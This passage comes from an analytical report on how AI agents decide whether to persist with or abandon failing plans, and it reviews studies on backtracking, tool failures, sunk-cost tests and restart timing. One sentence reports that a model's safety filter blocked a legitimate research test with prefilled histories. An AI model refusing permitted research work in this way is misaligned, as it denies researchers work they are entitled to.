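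Both agents received warnings. Each could send its draft to a subagent, a helper that saw only the finished paper and a review form. In fifteen rounds, this self-review never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, which made the papers more honest but no more interesting.

The feedback was less clear than that record suggests. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting some early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. The self-review verdicts were mostly "weak reject", which was milder than the experts' verdicts, and the self-reviews listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones. An agent could reasonably read such a review as a request for revisions. Because both papers were poor, the study can't show whether the self-reviewer would have accepted a good one.

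The harness allowed the agents to start over by giving the problem to a subagent whose context didn't include the failed approaches. The agents routinely used subagents for other work but rarely for this.

### Too stubborn, or too quick to give up?

Kirgis and colleagues count this as a failure to backtrack, because the agents fixed details but never reconsidered the whole project. But the same runs also support the opposite criticism, that the agents gave up too soon. They rejected their early ideas after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. They started with the most ambitious idea, so each hasty rejection left them with a weaker one. On this reading, the TabPFN agent went wrong mainly in the first 14 hours.

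Both readings can be true, since an agent can drop its good ideas too quickly and then persist too long with the rest. But the TabPFN run is weaker evidence of giving up too soon than it looks, because the agent was apparently right to drop the signals it tested. Nguyen, who had worked on the same problem, agreed that those signals don't work, though the agent's own tests were too small to prove it. The agent's mistake was to stop looking for other signals.

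It's unclear whether restarting would have helped. The agent had most of its budget left, so a fresh attempt would have had almost as much time as the first. But the restart value also depends on whether a fresh attempt would have gone differently, which nobody measured. Two pilot runs suggest that it might not have. They used the same questions and the same model, but without extended reasoning, and produced papers too weak to send to the graders. If every attempt ends that way, the agent's main problem is that it can't answer the question, and turning back earlier wouldn't have helped. The study's coauthors disagree about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, and others blame "epistemic lock-in", meaning that the agent became trapped in an early belief.

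The rules may also have pushed the agents towards bad papers. The task required a paper, so an agent that had run out of promising ideas after 14 hours couldn't say so and stop. The closest it could come to giving up was to report a negative result, as Kirgis and colleagues partly acknowledge.

The researchers repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness, to check that their results didn't depend on one model or harness. Whenever the agent stopped early, the harness had another model review the paper and then set the agent to work again. The agent still ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new, as in the earlier runs.

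But it used its budget very differently. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of those two days testing hypotheses, and began to scale up a candidate only when most of the money was gone. Kirgis and colleagues say that this run reproduced nearly all the failures they had identified, but their description of it doesn't mention a failure to backtrack. The problem looks more like exploring for too long than committing too early. The run is therefore better evidence that agents struggled with open-ended research than that they don't backtrack.

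Five runs on two questions are also very few. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and several of the lead researchers disclose that they had publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The harness bug forced 14 resets in the TabPFN run and five in the personas run, and each reset erased some of the agent's context. The study dates from the summer of 2026 and left out Anthropic's strongest model at the time because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in AI research.

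### Continuing and quitting after a tool fails

*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports thousands of much shorter runs, in which twelve models attempted 1,106 tasks built for the study with deliberately faulty tools. A tool might time out, rename a field, lose part of a request or contradict another tool. Every task still had at least one route to the right answer. The models solved between 21% and 51% of the tasks.

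The researchers sorted the 8,130 failed runs into four groups.

| Group | What the agent did | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffective continuation | Kept using tools heavily after the first error but didn't recover | 48.6% |
| Early abandonment | Stopped early or gave an invalid answer | 26.7% |
| Answer synthesis failure | Used the tools but drew the wrong answer from the results | 13.4% |
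| Under-utilisation | Used too few of the tools | 11.3% |

The finding that agents persist too long about twice as often as they give up too soon depends heavily on how the researchers defined the two failures. They measured the number of tool calls after the first error and the total number of calls divided by the number of tools in the task. They set the cutoffs at the medians, which were three calls and a ratio of 1.

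Suppose a task involves four tools. An agent calls one, gets an error, makes three more calls and then gives a wrong answer. That run already reaches both cutoffs, although few people would consider three more calls stubborn. A median also splits a sample roughly in half however persistent the agents are, so if every agent became twice as persistent, the cutoffs would rise and the groups might stay about the same size.

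The set-up also gave agents little chance to persist too long. Each run had at most ten rounds, with one action per round, and the instructions allowed only one retry per failed tool unless the agent had received a hint. "Early abandonment" includes agents that finished with an invalid answer, which isn't the same as giving up. Because every task had a solution, giving up was never correct in this benchmark.

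Comparisons between models are more informative, since the same cutoffs apply to all of them. GLM-5.1 solved 42% of the tasks and Qwen3-30B solved 40%, but they tended to fail in different ways. Early abandonment made up 48% of GLM-5.1's failures and ineffective continuation 39%, compared with 5% and 79% for Qwen3-30B. The most accurate model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, had the highest share of early abandonment, at 58%. A rule that makes agents stop sooner might therefore save Qwen3-30B some wasted effort but make Doubao's most common failure even more frequent.

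Tian and colleagues also tested two ways to rescue failed runs, using 200 tasks and five models. They gave each agent that failed either a short explanation of what was wrong with the tools or ten more rounds with a record of the failed attempt, which amounts to a restart with notes. The explanation raised success rates by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points, but the extra rounds raised them by only 3.5 to 11.5.

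Most of these agents were capable of finishing the task but didn't know what was broken, and more effort alone rarely helped them find out. The explanations came from the same process that had broken the tools, so they were probably better than any diagnosis an agent could make for itself. Even so, the gap is a good reason to use part of a budget for diagnosis before trying again.

### Fewer edit loops, but still some wrong starts

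Coding agents now get stuck in loops of failed edits much less often. Early agents often broke a file with an edit, tried to correct it, broke it again and continued until the run ended. In the original paper on SWE-agent, a harness for fixing software bugs, such loops accounted for 23.4% of GPT-4's failures. *RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in less than 4% of failures by newer models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On Linux tasks, reaching the 100-step limit was the main problem in only about 5% of failed runs.

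The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks and programming languages. GPT-5.2 assigned the newer labels, and Li and colleagues report that its labels differed from manual ones by up to 20%, a margin bigger than the whole category. Still, the fall is large, and it fits the shadow evaluations, where the agents got past nearly every technical obstacle.

An agent that no longer repeats broken edits can still make a long series of successful edits while following a bad plan, as in the installation example.

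RepoLaunch sets up other people's code, so its own failures are closer to that example. One agent chooses a base image, a ready-made environment that usually includes a particular version of the programming language. A second agent then installs and builds the software on top of it. If a check fails, the work goes back to the second agent, not the first, so the system can keep attempting repairs without reconsidering the base image.

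A wrong base image caused between 2% (JavaScript and TypeScript) and 13% (Java) of build failures, depending on the language. These figures may be too low, because someone labelling a run can easily mistake a wrong version for a missing dependency.

In 10% to 21% of build failures, depending on the language or operating system, the code had faults that made it impossible to build without changing the source. RepoLaunch's agents had no file editor, because they had to preserve the original bugs, so the best they could do in these cases was stop early. In C and C++, by contrast, 61% of build failures came from commands that ran out of time or memory. Li and colleagues blame large projects and a 30-minute limit on each command, and expect that most of these builds would succeed with more resources, so the agents' approach may have been sound.

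### Differences between models

Newer models may also fail in ways that are harder to notice. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can use the release notes for a program's next version to make all the changes. A correct solution to one of its 48 tasks edits 21 files on average.

GPT-5-mini classified each failed SWE-agent run by its main cause. "Stuck in loop" meant that the agent kept reading, editing or testing without real progress. "Gave up prematurely" meant that it stopped while reasonable next steps remained.

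Older OpenAI models, such as GPT-4o and o3, had more of both problems than GPT-5. More than 60% of GPT-5's failures came from misreading or ignoring the requirements and, in effect, solving the wrong task. DeepSeek-R1 often got stuck in loops, while Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder mostly wrote code that did the wrong thing. Stronger models also took more turns on harder tasks and fewer on easy ones, so a long run wasn't necessarily a bad sign.

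The change from loops to misreadings can make a bad approach harder to catch early. An agent in a loop produces a stream of errors, but one that has misunderstood the task may work smoothly until the final tests.

These differences are only suggestive. GPT-5 solved 10 of the 48 tasks in SWE-agent, so its percentages describe the 38 runs that failed, and relabelling one run would shift them by 2.6 points. Le and colleagues had not yet compared GPT-5-mini's labels with human judgements. The harness also greatly affected some models' results. GLM-4.7 solved 19 tasks in SWE-agent but only two in OpenHands, another coding harness, so a pattern that looks like a trait of the model may come from the combination of model and harness.

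### What failure categories can prove

One objection is that model judges are unreliable too, and that checking them with other models raises the same problem. In their paper on log analysis, Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one particular behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task. They also argue that reading a few runs closely is worth more than spending the same money on extra runs.

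That is convincing for some labels, since a model can probably tell whether an agent ran the same command six times. It is less convincing for "gave up prematurely", because the judge has to predict what would have happened if the agent had continued. Asking a judge to find the step where a run first went wrong raises similar problems. The same paper recommends comparing a judge's labels with human ones on runs that weren't used to write the rubric. By that standard, the SWE-EVO labels are still untested, and the RepoLaunch labels have been checked only roughly.

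Categories can also mislead when they cover only failed runs. Suppose that 150 agents keep trying after an error and 60 succeed, while another 50 stop and 5 succeed. Agents that kept trying account for 90 of the 135 failures, or two thirds. Persistence would look like the main problem, although the persistent agents succeeded four times as often. Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend counting each behaviour in both successful and failed runs before drawing conclusions. The four groups in the tool-failure study cover only failures, so we can't conclude from them that continuing was a mistake.

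Even that comparison wouldn't show whether agents persist too long or stop too soon, because agents may stop more often on harder tasks. Whether an agent did either depends on what would have happened if it had chosen differently, so an evaluator has to compare its chances of success from the same point in a run if it continues and if it starts afresh. None of these studies included that comparison. The extra ten rounds in the tool-failure study come closest, but they began only after the run had failed, and the reported gain is an average over agents that had quit early and agents that had kept going.

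A label doesn't explain an agent's behaviour either. An agent may stay with a bad plan because it has no better idea, because its instructions require a finished product, or because it gives weight to the effort it has already made. These causes can produce identical logs, so telling them apart takes an experiment that varies past effort while keeping the agent's prospects the same.

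## Testing whether past effort keeps an agent on a failing path

Psychologists have run experiments of this kind on people for decades, and researchers have recently adapted them to language models. In the most careful test so far, most models changed strategy less often after working on a dead end. But the effect was usually small, and it may not be a sunk-cost effect in the human sense.

### The effect in people

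Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, demonstrated the sunk cost effect with two scenarios. They asked 48 students to imagine running an airline company that had put $10 million into developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, another firm began selling a plane that was also invisible to radar and was much faster and far more economical. Forty-one of the students (85%) said they would spend the last 10% of the money to finish their plane. Another 60 students read that an employee had suggested using the last $1 million of research funds to develop such a plane, with the same rival already on sale. Only 10 of them (17%) said they would spend the money.

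The remaining cost and the rival were the same in both stories. Some students might have refused because a $1 million plane sounded cheap and inferior, so Arkes and Blumer repeated the second story with a price of $10 million. Again, 10 of 60 said yes.

Past spending also made people more optimistic. Students who read that the company had already invested put the plane's chance of financial success at 41% on average, compared with 34% for the others. If agents had the same bias, asking an agent how likely its plan is to work would be a poor way to judge whether it should continue.

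Arkes and Blumer found some evidence outside questionnaires too. A university theatre sold season tickets at the full price of $15 or at a randomly assigned discount of $2 or $7. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, while the discount groups used 3.32 and 3.29. The difference was no longer significant in the second half, and each group had fewer than 20 people.

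Barry Staw proposed in 1976 that people persist to justify decisions they feel responsible for. In Staw's experiment, business students who were responsible for a failed investment put more money into it than those whose investment had succeeded. Later researchers have had trouble reproducing this. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt with mixed results and one that failed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support. People also show the sunk-cost effect when they aren't responsible for the decision. When Arkes and Blumer told the airline story about somebody else's company, 64% still wanted to finish the plane, compared with 5% when the company had spent nothing.

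Agents use steps and tokens, so the closest human evidence concerns effort rather than money. Earlier experiments on mental effort had given inconsistent results. In 2026, *Throwing good effort after bad*, by Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues, reported a clear effect in 36 people in a laboratory and 89 online. Participants chose whether to take on small "projects", each of which required solving an arithmetic problem and had a stated 40%, 50% or 60% chance of success. Some projects then turned out to need a second problem, and participants who refused to solve it lost any chance of a reward.

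The researchers compared these second choices with choices about new projects. Their regressions imply that a typical participant in the laboratory would accept a new project about 75% of the time but continue a started one about 93% of the time. Online, the figures were about 62% and 93%.

The comparison has some weaknesses. People reached the second choice only if they had accepted the first, so the projects they had already started may over-represent moments when they felt like working. They had also spent more time on those projects, and Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate effort from time. The first problem's difficulty mattered only when the next one was hard.

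### When past effort is a good reason to continue

A decision-maker can sometimes judge from past investment how close success is. The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes an argument by McAfee and colleagues (2007) that a rational decision-maker can ignore the amount already invested only if the completion hazard, the chance that the next unit of investment finishes a still-unfinished project, is exactly constant. An agent that has ruled out nine of the ten settings that could be causing a bug has good reason to try the tenth, but an agent on its fourth workaround has usually learned that its approach is less likely to succeed than it first appeared.

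The essay also points out that someone who always moves to the most promising project, but overrates new projects, may never finish anything. *Proxy measures, sunk costs, and Chesterton's fence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that past investment reflects earlier judgements, which may have rested on information that has since been lost. This could easily apply to an agent whose harness has trimmed its history, because the work on disk may be the only remaining sign that the agent had a good reason for its plan.

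A test for the sunk-cost effect therefore has to hold both the available evidence and the future prospects constant. Maestripieri and Alleva did this with mice in a 1991 experiment that the essay describes. They measured how fiercely mothers defended their litters from an intruder. Some mothers had raised four pups from birth and others eight. A third group had raised eight until the researchers removed four a few hours before the intruder arrived.

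Mothers who had lost four of their eight pups fought about as hard as mothers who had only ever had four, and both groups fought less hard than mothers who still had eight. If past investment mattered, the mothers who had lost pups should have fought harder than those who had only ever had four. To control for the disturbance, the researchers also took four pups from another group of mothers and returned them after ten minutes. A good test on agents needs a similar control, because adding a history of failed work also changes other things, such as the amount of text the model has to read.

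### Written decisions about money

Early tests on language models copied the human ones by giving the model a story and asking for a decision. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested OpenAI's o4-mini with a version of Staw's experiment. The model chose which of a company's two divisions should receive $10 million for research, learned how that division had performed, and then split another $20 million between the two. In other trials, a predecessor had made the first choice. Each combination of responsibility and outcome had 500 trials.

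After bad results, the model gave the original division $4.65 million on average if it had made the first choice itself, and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. After good results, it gave about $14 million in both cases. The model thus invested slightly less after a failure when it was responsible for the first choice, the reverse of Staw's finding.

In another experiment, the model advised an executive. It never endorsed reinvesting in a division that had done badly, but it also rarely endorsed reinvesting in one that had done well (5.6% of trials), so its seemingly rational refusals in the first case weren't just a response to the bad results.

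In two further experiments, o4-mini did favour failing divisions. When two copies of the model decided as equals, they escalated their investment in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one copy had the final say. Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. The average share of the money going to one division was 0.462 in one group and 0.992 in the other. The groups were almost the same size, so the overall average should be about 0.73, but Barkett and colleagues report 0.487.

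In the other experiment, the model played a finance executive who had championed a failing division for over two decades. The executive was getting divorced, had a child's college tuition to pay, and held stock options tied to the division. On average, the model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget.

Neither experiment had a matching condition without the past commitment. This is a serious problem for the story about the executive, because someone with those stock options has a selfish reason to prop up the division no matter how much the company has already spent on it. A fair control would be a newly hired executive with the same options and bills.

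Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, included a control and found that prior investment had almost no effect. gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, read business stories with or without a sentence about prior investment and decided whether to continue. Bose varied whether the prompt named the experiment, whether the story was a textbook one or newly invented, and whether the model had an agreeable personality, a disagreeable one or none. In nine of the twelve combinations, the sentence did not change how often the model continued. In the other three, it changed the rate by less than 2 percentage points, compared with about 35 points in people.

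Naming the experiment in the prompt was a useful check because it can greatly change a model's behaviour. In a classic conformity test, the same model never followed an obviously wrong group when the prompt didn't name the experiment, but did so 83% of the time when it did. Naming the sunk-cost experiment had no such effect.

The stories may have removed the effect, though, because they explicitly describe continuing as having poor prospects and abandoning the project as more cost-effective. A model that follows this assessment will abandon the project in both versions, so its choices won't differ between them.

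This doesn't fully explain the gap between the model and people, since the students in the airline study also read that the rival plane was better, and most continued anyway. But it does limit how far the result applies to agents, which usually have to infer from a series of failures that a plan is bad. Past work could distort that inference even if it doesn't influence a decision where the prompt supplies the answer.

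Malberg and colleagues' earlier survey of many biases in language models also relied on single written prompts. Xiao and Yu (2026) point out in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* that a model answering such a prompt never has to gather evidence, so its history cannot affect what it looks for.

### Putting agents on a dead end

Xiao and Yu tested agents that had to search for their answers. They generated 200 small fictional worlds, each made up of about two dozen documents of one or two sentences. Because the names and facts were invented, the models couldn't answer from memory. An agent could search by keyword or open a document, up to 12 times in total.

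In one world, the question is which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. Four documents lead to the answer. They show that the curator came from a particular delegation, that Dagny Hollman led that delegation and served as curator, that Hollman later left to start an organisation in the town of Harrowgate, and that this organisation was Cobalt Laboratories. Another trail leads from the organising committee through Ilsa Kalvane to the company Meridian Analytics, but it is unrelated to the answer.

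Each agent attempted each question from three starting points:

- **No history:** the agent saw only the question.
- **Dead-end history:** the record showed ten earlier searches along the wrong trail, with the results that the search tool would really have returned.
- **Neutral history:** the record showed ten earlier searches in the same layout, but the results had nothing to do with either trail. The total length was within 5% of that of the dead-end history.

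The researchers wrote these searches into the agent's record, a technique called prefilling. The agent hadn't run any of them, and they didn't count against the 12 calls. The researchers then told the agent to continue its investigation from where it had left off. A run counted as a switch if at least one of the agent's new searches returned mostly documents from the correct trail.

With no history, all nine models that took this test switched in every run. Their results with the two histories were as follows.

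| Model | Switched after neutral history | Switched after dead-end history | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next (Alibaba) | 87% | 23.5% | 63.5 |
| GLM-5 (Z.AI) | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 100% | 85% | 15.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 100% | 92% | 8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 |
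| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 100% | 95% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 (MiniMax) | 100% | 100% | 0.0 |

Eight of the nine models switched less often after the dead end, and all eight drops were statistically reliable. Opus 5 had a larger drop than its smaller relative Haiku 4.5, so the effect doesn't simply fade as models improve. A tenth model, Claude Fable 5, couldn't take this test because its safety filter blocked the fabricated histories.

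Xiao and Yu's neutral history separates the effect of the dead end's content from the effect of having a long history of any kind. Qwen3-Next's switching rate was 100% with no history, 87% after the neutral history, and 23.5% after the dead end. Of the 76.5-point drop after the dead end, 13 points therefore came from having a long history, and the other 63.5 came from the dead end's content.

The neutral history also contains as much work as the dead-end one. The other eight models switched every time after the neutral history, so past effort in itself had no visible effect on them. They were reluctant to switch only after effort in a particular direction.

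### Is it a sunk-cost effect?

If Staw's explanation applied to agents, an agent would stick with its own failed work more than with someone else's. Xiao and Yu tested this by giving agents a written summary of the dead-end steps, described either as the agent's own work so far or as notes from a previous assistant. None of the ten models showed a statistically reliable difference. The estimate for Qwen3-Next was in the opposite direction, with 8 points less switching after the other assistant's work.

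This counts against an explanation based on responsibility, but less strongly for Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For each of these models, the estimated difference was zero, with the same margin of error as in comparisons where every run switched. They therefore probably switched every time, whoever had supposedly done the work, and a difference can't appear if both rates are 100%.

If so, the form of the history may matter more for Opus 5 than who did the work. The model failed to switch in 15% of runs when the dead-end work appeared as its own tool calls, but apparently in none when it read a summary of the same steps.

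That would fit an explanation based on context continuation. A language model produces text that fits what came before, so after ten searches about an organising committee, an eleventh is a likely next step, even without anything like pride or regret. A summary describes the searches but doesn't give the model a sequence of tool calls to extend. The explanation also fits the results for Qwen3-Next, whose switching rate had already dropped sharply after only two dead-end steps, too few to be a large investment.

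But simple imitation can't be the whole explanation, because the neutral history is also a sequence of ten searches, and eight models abandoned it every time.

Unlike the neutral history, the dead end looks like a lead. It runs from the event to a named person and then to a named company, so an agent could reasonably believe it was close to the answer or had even found it. An agent that stopped searching and named Meridian Analytics would count as not having switched, even though its mistake would be a false belief about the evidence rather than an attachment to past work. The instruction to continue from where it left off may have made this worse, since after the dead-end history it amounts to a suggestion to keep following the committee.

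A false belief can steer an agent's search even when the agent has put no work into it. In a separate experiment, Xiao and Yu added a user's tentative wrong guess to the question. GPT-5.6 Luna's searches then found documents supporting the right answer in only 20.5% of runs, down from 76%. Opus 5 was as accurate with the wrong guess as without it, but the dead-end history did affect it. The two models may therefore get stuck for different reasons.

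A test could separate the explanations by adding a final search result that rules out the lead, such as a document stating that nobody on the committee ever founded an organisation. An agent that had only misjudged the lead should then switch, but one that was continuing a pattern might not.

Xiao and Yu also let agents do the dead-end work themselves. They rigged the first five searches to favour the wrong trail and counted only switches after that. Qwen3-Next switched in 12% of its 200 runs, but this low rate may reflect stopping too soon rather than extreme persistence. Only 25 runs lasted long enough to include an unrigged search, and the agent switched in 24 of them. The other 175 ended before it had a fair chance to switch.

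Opus 5 reached an unrigged search in all but one of its runs and switched in 85% of them, the same rate as with the prefilled dead end. This is some evidence that fabricated histories can stand in for real ones. Haiku 4.5 switched much less often than it did with the prefilled history, in 49% of the 76 runs that reached an unrigged search. These figures are hard to interpret because the experiment had no neutral version and the runs that lasted beyond five poor searches weren't a random sample.

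### Persistence without a matched comparison

Other experiments have measured how long models persist, without isolating the role of past effort. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, had five models play a fishing game that other researchers had designed to study the sunk-cost fallacy in people. The player fills a net with one kind of animal, such as crabs, and on each turn accepts an offer of either more crabs or fish or octopuses. Switching animals empties the net. The offers sometimes jump suddenly, so switching can be worthwhile even when the net is nearly full.

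The researchers calculated how much better switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. An ideal player would score 0. A positive score means the player persisted too long, and a negative score means it switched too early.

| Player | Persistence score | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
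| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched too rarely to get a score. It abandoned its first choice of animal in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of them. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate people, switched too often and filled the fewest nets of the models in the table.

This is better evidence of excessive persistence than a count of steps, because the researchers compared each choice with a calculated optimum. That calculation has to account for the contents of the net, since a nearly full net really is closer to producing a reward.

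But a player that misjudged how the offers would change, or simply repeated its last choice, would also get a positive score, even if past effort had no influence on it. Molinaro and colleagues suspect that Qwen3 32B's human-like score reflects generally poor play, because the model also chose worse alternatives when it switched. A suitable control would compare the choices of players who had half filled a net themselves with those of players given a net that somebody else had half filled.

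In another of their experiments, players chose which potions to brew and tried to discover the recipes. GPT-5.4 tended to repeat the same choices whether or not they had worked. Changing goals in this game didn't destroy any progress, so a model may repeat itself even when it has no investment to protect.

*The Autonomous Sunk-Cost Fallacy* (2026), from Neuralchemy labs, applies the sunk-cost label to agents that build and tune machine-learning systems. The researchers gave 13 models very high round limits to see whether they would stop on their own once results stopped improving. They report that both leading models and general-purpose local ones got stuck in unproductive loops, while recent models specialised for code stopped when results levelled off.

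The wasted computing is a problem whatever its cause. But an agent may continue past a plateau because it expects a late improvement, or because it treats a generous limit on rounds as an instruction to use them all. To attribute its behaviour to sunk costs, the researchers would need to show that an agent that hadn't done the earlier work would stop sooner, given the same results and the same number of rounds left.

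Suppose 70 of 100 agents continue after 50 rounds of work. If 70 of 100 fresh agents shown the same results also continue, past effort doesn't explain the persistence. If only 40 of them continue, past effort may explain the difference of 30 percentage points.

Equal continuation rates can also hide a bias if the two groups have different information. An agent that has seen five repairs fail should be more willing to drop its plan than one that has seen only the current files. If both continue equally often, the first agent may be giving its failures too little weight.

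### How to run the test

A developer can adapt these methods to a real agent. In the installation example, the test would start from a saved machine state with Python 3.12, an old release of the numerical library and a patched build file.

1. **Choose the decision points.** From each saved state, run the agent several times with the current approach and several times with a new one, to see which succeeds more often. Include some states where changing approach is clearly better and some where continuing is. Otherwise, an agent that drops every plan would get a perfect score.
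2. **Write different histories that lead to the same state.** Vary one thing at a time, and keep the remaining budget, the files and the tools the same.
3. **Let the agent judge the plan for itself.** The history should include the error messages but no statement that the plan has poor prospects. The final instruction should be neutral, such as "complete the task", rather than "continue where you left off".
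4. **Define a change of approach in advance.** Here, it could be installing Python 3.11 or asking the user's permission to do so. Record early stops and final success separately.
5. **Run a pilot, then use enough pairs.** If the agent nearly always switches, or almost never does, the test may miss a real effect. Xiao and Yu used about 200 pairs per model and could detect drops of 4 or 5 points when the baseline was 100%. When Qwen3-Next's results varied more in the ownership test, the margin of error was nearly 8 points in each direction.

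Each possible cause of persistence needs its own pair of histories.

| Histories to compare | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| A long neutral history and no history | Long histories make the agent less likely to change approach |
| Work on the failing approach and neutral work of the same length | Something about this approach holds the agent, either past effort or what it has come to believe |
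| More and less effort on the failing approach, with the same evidence and total length | A sunk-cost effect |
| The agent's own work and another agent's, in the same format | Responsibility for the work matters |
| A full record of tool calls and a summary with the same facts | The agent is continuing a pattern in its context |

The sunk-cost comparison is the hardest to set up, because extra effort usually brings extra information. One solution is to add effort that reveals nothing about the plan. In one history, a network fault that has since been fixed forces the agent to download the old library 20 times. In the other, the download works on the first try, but the agent has spent the same number of steps on unrelated housekeeping. Both agents know the same amount about the Python version and have the same budget left.

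If agents switch to Python 3.11 in 80% of runs after the housekeeping but only 60% after the repeated downloads, the 20-point difference is good evidence of a sunk-cost effect. If the only large difference is between tool calls and summaries, the developer should look at how the harness presents the history instead.

Developers also need to test any remedy on their own model. In Xiao and Yu's experiment with wrong guesses, an instruction to look for evidence against the leading hypothesis raised Qwen3-Next's accuracy by 23 points but lowered MiniMax M2.5's by 10.5. The test should also include states where continuing is the better choice.

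## Measuring whether an agent turned back at the right time

Suppose two agents each have 100 steps for a task, and both start with an approach that can't work. One drops it at step 12 and finishes at step 60, while the other drops it at step 45 and finishes at step 98. Both count as passes, so the pass rate doesn't show that the second agent would have failed if the task had needed three more steps.

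Like the sunk-cost test, a test of timing needs some cases where the agent should turn back and some where it should continue. Ideally, it also has a few where nothing works and the agent should stop. The most direct way to sort cases into these groups is to go back to a point in a run and try both continuing and starting over.

### Replaying a failed run

Shen and colleagues, who formulated the restart rule, did this for agents that fix bugs. Their main agent ran Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, in a minimal harness with a budget of 100 steps. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source Python projects, with tests that check each fix.

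The agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each. It solved 77 of them every time and 28 of them never. The researchers studied failures only on the 21 tasks it solved two to six times. If an agent never solves a task, no step in a failed run can be the one that ended its chance of success.

They then took each failed run through four stages.

1. **Replay.** They started a fresh copy of the machine and ran the recorded commands again in order, comparing each result and each changed file with the original. If anything differed, they discarded the run. About a quarter of the runs failed this check, typically because a command printed random values.
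2. **Resume.** They saved the machine's state at every fifth step up to step 50 and every tenth step after that. From each saved state, they gave the agent its original history and let it carry on eight times with the steps it had left. The share of successes is an estimate of V, the chance of success if the agent continues.
3. **Zoom in.** Eight attempts give only a rough estimate, since four successes out of eight would fit a true chance anywhere from about 22% to 78%. Where V seemed to fall by at least 25 percentage points between neighbouring states, the researchers tested the steps in between. They then raised the number of attempts to 32 on each side of the largest drop.
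4. **Certify a point of no return.** They looked for the earliest step from which the upper confidence limit on V stayed below 15%. If 24 attempts from a state all fail, the limit is about 10%, which is low enough. A single success raises it to 19%, which isn't.

This produced a curve of the agent's chance of success for each of 47 failed runs, all with a certified point of no return.

In one run, the agent was fixing a layout bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. It confirmed the bug and, at step 5, read the relevant code. Of 32 attempts continued from that point, 9 succeeded. The agent then decided that the fault must be in a different part of the library and, at step 6, searched for a file. None of 32 attempts continued from there succeeded. The search itself was harmless, and the agent didn't edit any project files until step 23, but it had already settled on the wrong explanation by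 step 6.

### Sudden and gradual failures

The largest drop came at a median of 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. The point of no return came a median of six steps after the drop. An agent can therefore lose its chance of completing a task before it has built any workarounds.

Shen and colleagues classed 17 failures as sudden, meaning that a single drop made up at least half of the total loss in the chance of success, and 30 as gradual. In one gradual failure on SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, 6 of 8 attempts from step 5 succeeded. The agent then pursued a wrong idea about the bug for about twenty steps, and its chance of success fell gradually until the point of no return at step 28. Picking one step as the place where it should have turned back would be arbitrary.

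Even with hundreds of attempts, the method often can't identify the exact step where the chance of success fell most. In simulations based on the measured curves, the full procedure found that step only 28% of the time. The point of no return is more dependable, because it requires only that the chance of success is low from there on.

An agent's chances can also improve during a run that ends in failure. In another SymPy run, 2 of 8 attempts succeeded from the start and 5 of 8 from step 40, and a second set of eight attempts gave the same counts. The largest drop in the success rate came at step 42. The agent was right to persist for the first 40 steps, although someone who saw only the result might think it should have given up early.

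### What restarting gained

The restart point is the first step that meets the restart rule, which uses a margin of 10 percentage points. Only 30 of the 47 runs had a restart point. In the other 17, a fresh attempt's chances of success had also fallen by the time the agent's had.

The agent's runs in this setting took about 61 steps on average, so an agent that restarts as late as step 50 of 100 rarely has time to finish. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting every run still going at step 50 would cut the expected success rate on these tasks from 44% to 5%.

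They made the same calculation for several other rules.

| When to restart | Expected success |
|---|---|
| Never | 44% |
| At the measured restart point | 57% |
| At the certified point of no return | 53% |
| At the step an AI judge marks as the first mistake | 36% to 41%, depending on the judge |
| Always at step 10 | 37% |

They also tried real restarts, with eight fresh runs for each of the 30 restart points. The runs succeeded 39% of the time, compared with a predicted 45% for restarting and 26% for continuing.

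Results for individual tasks varied widely around the average. On one task from the web framework Django, 18 of 24 real restarts succeeded, while continuing would have worked about a third of the time. On another Django task, the original runs suggested that a quarter of restarts would succeed, but none of the 24 did.

The second task shows a weakness in the method. All its restart points were at step 0, before the agent had done anything, as were 13 of the 30 restart points overall. Continuing from step 0 is the same as starting afresh, so any measured gap between them is luck, either because the original eight runs went unusually well or because the later attempts went unusually badly. As the researchers acknowledge, picking the cases where restarting looks best makes the predictions too optimistic. The real restarts did not beat the prediction in any of these 13 cases, and they fell short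 of it in nine.

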